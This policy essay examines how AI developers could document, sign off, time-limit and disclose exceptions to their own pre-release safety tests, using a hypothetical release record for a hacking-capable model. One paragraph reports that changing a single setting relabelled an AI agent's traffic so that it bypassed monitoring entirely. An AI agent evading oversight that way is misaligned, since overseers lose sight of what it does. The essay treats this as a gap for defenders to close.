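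A developer's own sense of urgency may not be reliable. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) offers an economic explanation, using a model in which each company gets the full benefit of moving faster but counts only its own share of the danger. With three companies, removing the commercial prize for coming first closes an average of 65 per cent of the gap between racing and coordinating. This result comes from a model, not a measurement, but it suggests that a record should list the harm delay would do to the company separately from the harm it would do to everyone else.

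An outsider can still use the exact requirement, the rejected alternatives, the objections and the end date to check the decision, whether a general or a chief executive signs it. Withdrawal may even work better for AI than for aircraft or drugs, since a developer that runs a model on its own computers can cut off every user within hours. But a developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded, so temporary permission makes no sense for that kind of release, and the developer should finish the test first.

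### A worked record

A hypothetical developer has a new model that is good at finding flaws in software. The developer's rules require an outside team to spend six weeks trying to get round the model's safeguards against hacking. On 1 March the team is halfway through. A rival released a similar model on 25 February, and the sales department wants a general release now instead of on 22 March. The record might read as follows.

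| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unmet requirement | Release rule 7: an outside team must make 200 attempts over six weeks to get round the hacking safeguards before any customer has access. Done: 100 attempts in three weeks. |
| Hazard and people exposed | The model helps someone break into a computer system. The victim could be any organisation, including a hospital, where patients could die. Few potential victims are customers, and none has agreed to the risk. |
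| Reason for the hurry | The rival's release. The company's own tests rate the two models about equal. |
| Risk range and basis | 0.04 to 1.1 expected serious break-ins over three weeks, for the limited release below. Based on test results, account logs and expert judgment. |
| Cost of delay to the public | About 3 break-ins that customers would have prevented by fixing flaws sooner. |
| Cost of delay to the company | About $40 million in sales. Gives no weight to the case for exposing the public. |
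| Alternatives | General release: rejected, up to 11 break-ins. Three-week delay: rejected because of the public cost. Removing the hacking ability: rejected because the same ability finds the flaws. Release to verified businesses only: adopted. |
| Compensating safeguards | Identity checks. Staff review flagged conversations within an hour. Each day they send 20 forbidden requests through every platform to check that the filters work. |
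| Dissent | The head of safeguard testing objects that attackers can steal verified accounts. The company has added login checks, but the objection stands. |
| Signatory | Chief executive, by name, 1 March, before release. The lead outside evaluator, by name, concurs. |
| Expiry | Noon on 22 March. Customers return to the old model automatically unless the test has passed. |
| Withdrawal triggers | Five of the remaining 100 attempts succeed, a serious break-in involves the model, or a filter is off for an hour. Any of these brings back the old model within four hours. |
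| Publication | On 1 March: the exception, the risk range, the signatory and the expiry date. By 21 April: the rest, except working attack methods and sales figures. |

The risk range comes from multiplying three numbers. Based on the old model's logs, 150 verified accounts would be expected to seek help with a break-in over three weeks, compared with 1,500 in a general release. The testers bypassed the safeguards in 2 of 100 attempts, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 7 per cent for the true rate. A panel of specialists guessed that one in ten people who got such help would commit a serious break-in. The upper end of the range is therefore 150 × 0.07 × 0.1, or about 1.1 serious break-ins.

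That range accounts only for the uncertainty from the small number of attempts. If the panel should have guessed three in ten, the upper end would be about 3.2, enough to cancel the public benefit. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can create a false sense of precision, so the record should keep the inputs beside the result.

The public benefit is also an estimate. Trial customers used the model to fix about 300 serious flaws a week that the old model had missed, or 900 in three weeks. The rival's model would probably find 600 of those. If attackers exploit 1 in 100 of the remaining 300 before someone fixes them, the early release prevents three break-ins. A developer that cites a rival's model to make its own risk look smaller should apply the same discount to its benefits. Here the company has discounted the benefits but not the risk range.

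Separating the company's lost sales from the public's lost protection changes the result of weighing a delay. If a serious break-in costs its victim $200,000 on average, a general release would cause at most about $2.2 million in expected losses. That is far less than the $40 million in sales, but the company would receive the $40 million and strangers would bear the losses. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a market failure, in which companies have too little reason to prevent harm to third parties. If sales are left out, a general release could cause 11 break-ins to prevent three, while the limited release could cause about one.

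Even the limited release is debatable. William Saunders, who spent three years at OpenAI, argues in *Principles for the AGI Race* that a developer shouldn't impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. He suggests that benefits perhaps ten times as large as the harms could be enough, to allow for mistakes in the estimates. Here the benefit is less than three times the harm, with three break-ins prevented against 1.1 caused. Saunders was mainly concerned with catastrophes, and a smaller margin may be enough for harm that victims can usually repair, but an outside evaluator could still reasonably refuse to concur.

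Saunders also warns companies against hurrying because they assume a race is close without checking, so the record states how the rival's model compares. The daily filter checks have a similar purpose, since Anthropic's filters were off on some platforms for eleven months without anyone noticing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes another gap, which METR found while testing Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents. Changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitoring entirely.

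### A version that hides the trade

The same company could fill in a similar form for a general release without writing anything false.

| Field | Entry | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Extensive outside testing, which will continue after launch | The rule requires six weeks, and three remain |
| Risk | Low | Two of 100 attempts succeeded, and there could be 11 break-ins |
| Benefits | Gives customers timely access to better security tools | The rival's launch set the date, and $40 million is at stake |
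| Alternatives | The company considered a range of release options | A limited release would cut the risk by about nine-tenths |
| Safeguards | Several layers of protection, with monitoring | Whether anyone checks that they are on |
| Approval | The safety committee reviewed the release | Who accepted the risk, and who objected |
| Duration | Under continuous review | An end date |

A reviewer can detect such a form by imagining the release a month later, with the test complete. If almost every entry could stay the same, the form doesn't show why the company is releasing the model now. It would also pass a check only for empty boxes. The reviewer also needs to see the test plan and the sales forecast.

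A summary can also lose doubts that were in the original. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic put the speed-up of its research below the twofold level that triggers its early warning. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement was defensible. But it left out a doubt that readers needed to know how close the company was to its threshold.

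### Who signs?

In the US military, more senior people decide whether to accept larger risks, and an AI developer could do the same. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains that many industries set two limits. Above the upper one, the risk is unacceptable. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. For a member of the public near a British nuclear plant, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. For AI, crossing a limit could oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, which might have a veto.

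The hypothetical developer might let its head of safety accept fewer than one expected break-in, require approval from both the chief executive and an outside evaluator for one to 100, and let nobody accept more than 100. It should apply these limits to the upper end of the risk range, so that if a shorter test widens the range, someone more senior has to decide.

The limited release, at 1.1 break-ins, is just above the first limit. A team that assumed 140 misusers instead of 150 would get 0.98 and would not have to take the decision to the chief executive. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that risk thresholds give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. As one remedy, they suggest having different assessors estimate different steps. The person counting accounts would then find it harder to aim for a particular total.

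Executives commonly make the final decision. Microsoft's policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assigns it to executive officers or their delegates. The recommendation they receive must include an argument that the model's marginal benefits outweigh any residual risk. Saunders was uncomfortable that OpenAI's chief executive was the main decision-maker and could override the safety advisers. He thinks people without a conflict of interest should at least take part in the decision.

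The argument for having the chief executive sign is that he or she can order a delay, pay for more testing and answer publicly for the result. Directors may know less about the model and may also own shares. It seems sensible to keep the chief executive as the signatory and rely on somebody else to object.

Employees are well placed to object, but they need protection. If they could lose their savings by recording dissent, an empty dissent field is little evidence that nobody objected. Saunders recalls that OpenAI's exit agreements threatened people with the loss of vested shares, in some cases worth millions of dollars, if they criticised the company after leaving. Under those terms, the company could have dismissed a dissenting adviser and then silenced them. OpenAI later took steps to undo the terms.

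Somebody also has to look for releases that should have had a record but didn't. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) proposes a team that is independent of senior management and reports to the board. Such a team could, for example, compare release dates with test dates. The paper notes that internal audit adds friction and that managers can capture it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) adds that the quality of the audit depends on how much technical information auditors can access.

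### Must an outsider agree?

An outside veto is easier to justify for exceptions than for every release, because a company that dislikes the veto can avoid it by following its own rule. Some evaluators now work inside the companies, which weakens the usual objection that outsiders would need weeks to understand the model, too long for an urgent procedure. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving access similar to an employee's.

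Charnock and colleagues recommend keeping such evaluators in place continuously. A named senior employee would have to respond to their findings. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board and, as the arrangement matures, the most serious would go to the government. The evaluators couldn't stop a release. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but a yearly compliance check would usually come too late for a three-week exception.

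Making the outsider independent enough is hard, because an evaluator that refuses too often may lose its access or its contract. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose financial ties, observe cooling-off periods when people move between auditing and industry, and explore payment arrangements that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. In the invented case, the evaluator represents potential victims who never chose it, which is a poor substitute for their consent but better than leaving them unrepresented.

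The rules also have to cover what happens when an outside reviewer misses a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed federal framework that would make evaluation by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, mandatory before release. The centre couldn't block a model, and the developer could release it if the centre missed a deadline. The requirement would therefore be weak if the centre had too few staff to finish evaluations on time. There is a case for a deadline on ordinary releases, because a slow agency could otherwise hold up a safe product indefinitely. But if the reviewer hasn't answered a request for an exception in time, the request should be treated as refused.

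A licensing system would go further. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that approval regulation deserves serious consideration. Under it, a developer would need permission before going ahead, much as a drug company needs the FDA's. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. It would let the government block or reverse a release that presents unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research. Under either system, an acceptance record could become an application for a temporary licence. The developer would then have an incentive to keep collecting data to earn a full licence, as Pfizer did after its EUA.

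A government can also block a model for bad reasons, and Amodei wants safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) writes that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". An official who stops a release should therefore have to complete a similar record, stating the danger, the evidence, the drawbacks of delay and the date the refusal expires.

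### How long should a permission last?

An exception should last as long as it takes to produce the missing evidence, which here is three weeks. Brundage and colleagues argue that AI audit findings should state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions fail, because a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A risk acceptance likewise needs both an end date and a list of conditions that would end it sooner.

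Expiry should also be automatic, so that the exception ends unless somebody acts to renew it. But customers will be relying on the model by 22 March, and switching it off will annoy them, so the company will be under more pressure to renew the exception than it was to grant it. It can reduce that pressure by warning customers of the expiry date and keeping the old model ready.

Renewing an exception once can be reasonable, such as when testers fall ill. A second renewal suggests that the company isn't following its rule. The company could allow one renewal, signed by someone more senior, after which it would have to pass the test, withdraw the model or openly change the rule. It should also count exceptions by requirement instead of by model. Otherwise it could skip the last three weeks of a six-week test on every new model without ever renewing an exception. If three of its last four releases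 did this, its testing requirement is now three weeks in practice.

The shorter rule might be right, since the final three weeks of testing may never reveal anything new. But even if the company has run ten full tests and found nothing new in those weeks, they could still reveal a problem in up to about a quarter of future tests. The company can learn whether those weeks matter only by finishing the test after each early release.

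Several small exceptions can add up to a large risk. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers tend to judge risks one at a time in their frameworks, which often include no guidance on how to combine them. According to Koessler and colleagues, US rocket regulators replaced separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. A developer could similarly list every exception in force on each new record and require their combined risk to stay below one limit.

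### What should the company publish?

Attackers would learn from a full record which safeguard is unfinished and when to try it. The record could also show rivals how the company trains and sells its models. The usual proposal is to give different readers different versions. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests publishing high-level summaries and sending sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties through secure channels. Brundage and colleagues would likewise give the full audit report to the board, the executives and sometimes a regulator.

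For the hypothetical release, the division might be as follows.

| Reader | What they receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Board and outside evaluator | Everything, including the two successful attacks and the sales forecast | Before the decision |
| Regulator | Everything except the sales forecast, unless it asks | On the day of release |
| Verified customers | The unfinished test, the expiry date and how to report a problem | Before they get access |
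| Public | That an exception exists, with its risk range, signatory and end date | On the day of release |
| Public | The requirement, the alternatives, the dissent and the test results | Within 30 days of expiry |

The delay protects the safeguard while it is most vulnerable, but it also keeps people outside the company from objecting to the details in time, so the outside evaluator's agreement matters more. The company can keep the $40 million figure private, but it should disclose that a rival's launch set the date, which the rival already knows.

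The company shouldn't decide alone what to remove. Charnock and colleagues would give developers a narrow right to redact sensitive information, while the evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether any cut affected the conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the value and limits of this arrangement. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR was able to disclose the removal and publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know how much is missing, but they can't check the conclusion themselves.

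A stricter rule would let the company withhold facts from the public version but require it to give the same risk range and statement of confidence as the private version. Anthropic would then have had to publish the sentence about plausibly exceeding a factor of two.

A developer's lawyers may still object, since a candid record can become evidence in court. Charnock and colleagues note that sharing documents with evaluators may also expose those documents to compelled disclosure. Readers can also miss a decision in a long report. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) gives the report's length as 186 pages. A two-page record at the front would help readers find the decision.

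### Risks that no signature should cover

Suppose the unfinished test concerned safeguards against biological weapons, and two of the first 100 attempts had succeeded. The company could fill in the same form, with the same signatures and expiry date. But if the estimate were wrong, thousands of people could die, and withdrawing the model four hours later wouldn't help them. A chief executive has no obvious right to accept that risk on their behalf in return for a three-week head start.

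Governments already prohibit some risks outright rather than managing them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) cites the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines as examples. It also describes work on AI that would combine firm guarantees against categorically unacceptable events with probability estimates for everything else.

Fixed limits are most useful when the person deciding is under pressure. Saunders recalls that when OpenAI was drafting its Preparedness Framework, a senior executive asked staff whether they couldn't imagine wanting to release a model with "Critical" risk. Almost anyone can, for example if a rival were about to release something worse. Staff argued for a commitment against such releases unless the company could reduce the risk, and OpenAI adopted one. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue that setting a limit in advance guards against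 motivated reasoning, because the company can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

The main objection is that nobody can estimate these risks well. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that, for now, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. A strict limit of 1 in a million may simply produce estimates of 1 in 2 million. It is also not obvious where to put the limit. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly probability that different industries and countries accept ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. The Dutch nuclear industry accepts a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people, but only 1 in a billion for one that kills 1,000. The limit is 10,000 times as strict for 100 times as many deaths because the rule is deliberately more averse to large accidents.

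A fixed limit could also do harm by delaying a model that would help researchers make a vaccine, or by keeping a careful developer's model off the market while people use a careless rival's. Case-by-case acceptance can take such circumstances into account, but the people deciding want to release the model and will nearly always be able to find a circumstance that favours release.

One answer is to base the limit on missing evidence instead of an estimated probability. The developer's rules could state that nobody may waive the test of its biological safeguards. The developer would then have to finish the test or release a version without the dangerous ability, whether people put the risk at 1 in a million or 1 in 10,000. An outsider could easily check that the rule was followed. The developer could still weaken the test, so changes to it would need outside agreement as well. Most other requirements,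 including the one in the worked record, could stay open to exceptions.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers developers and regulators a template for setting such limits but deliberately doesn't set them itself. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set them, because the harm would fall on the public. A shared limit also has a practical advantage, since a common rule reduces risk much more than restraint by one company in the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, now wants legislation to include speed limits that would prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. Such a limit would apply during development, before an executive had a release to sign off on.
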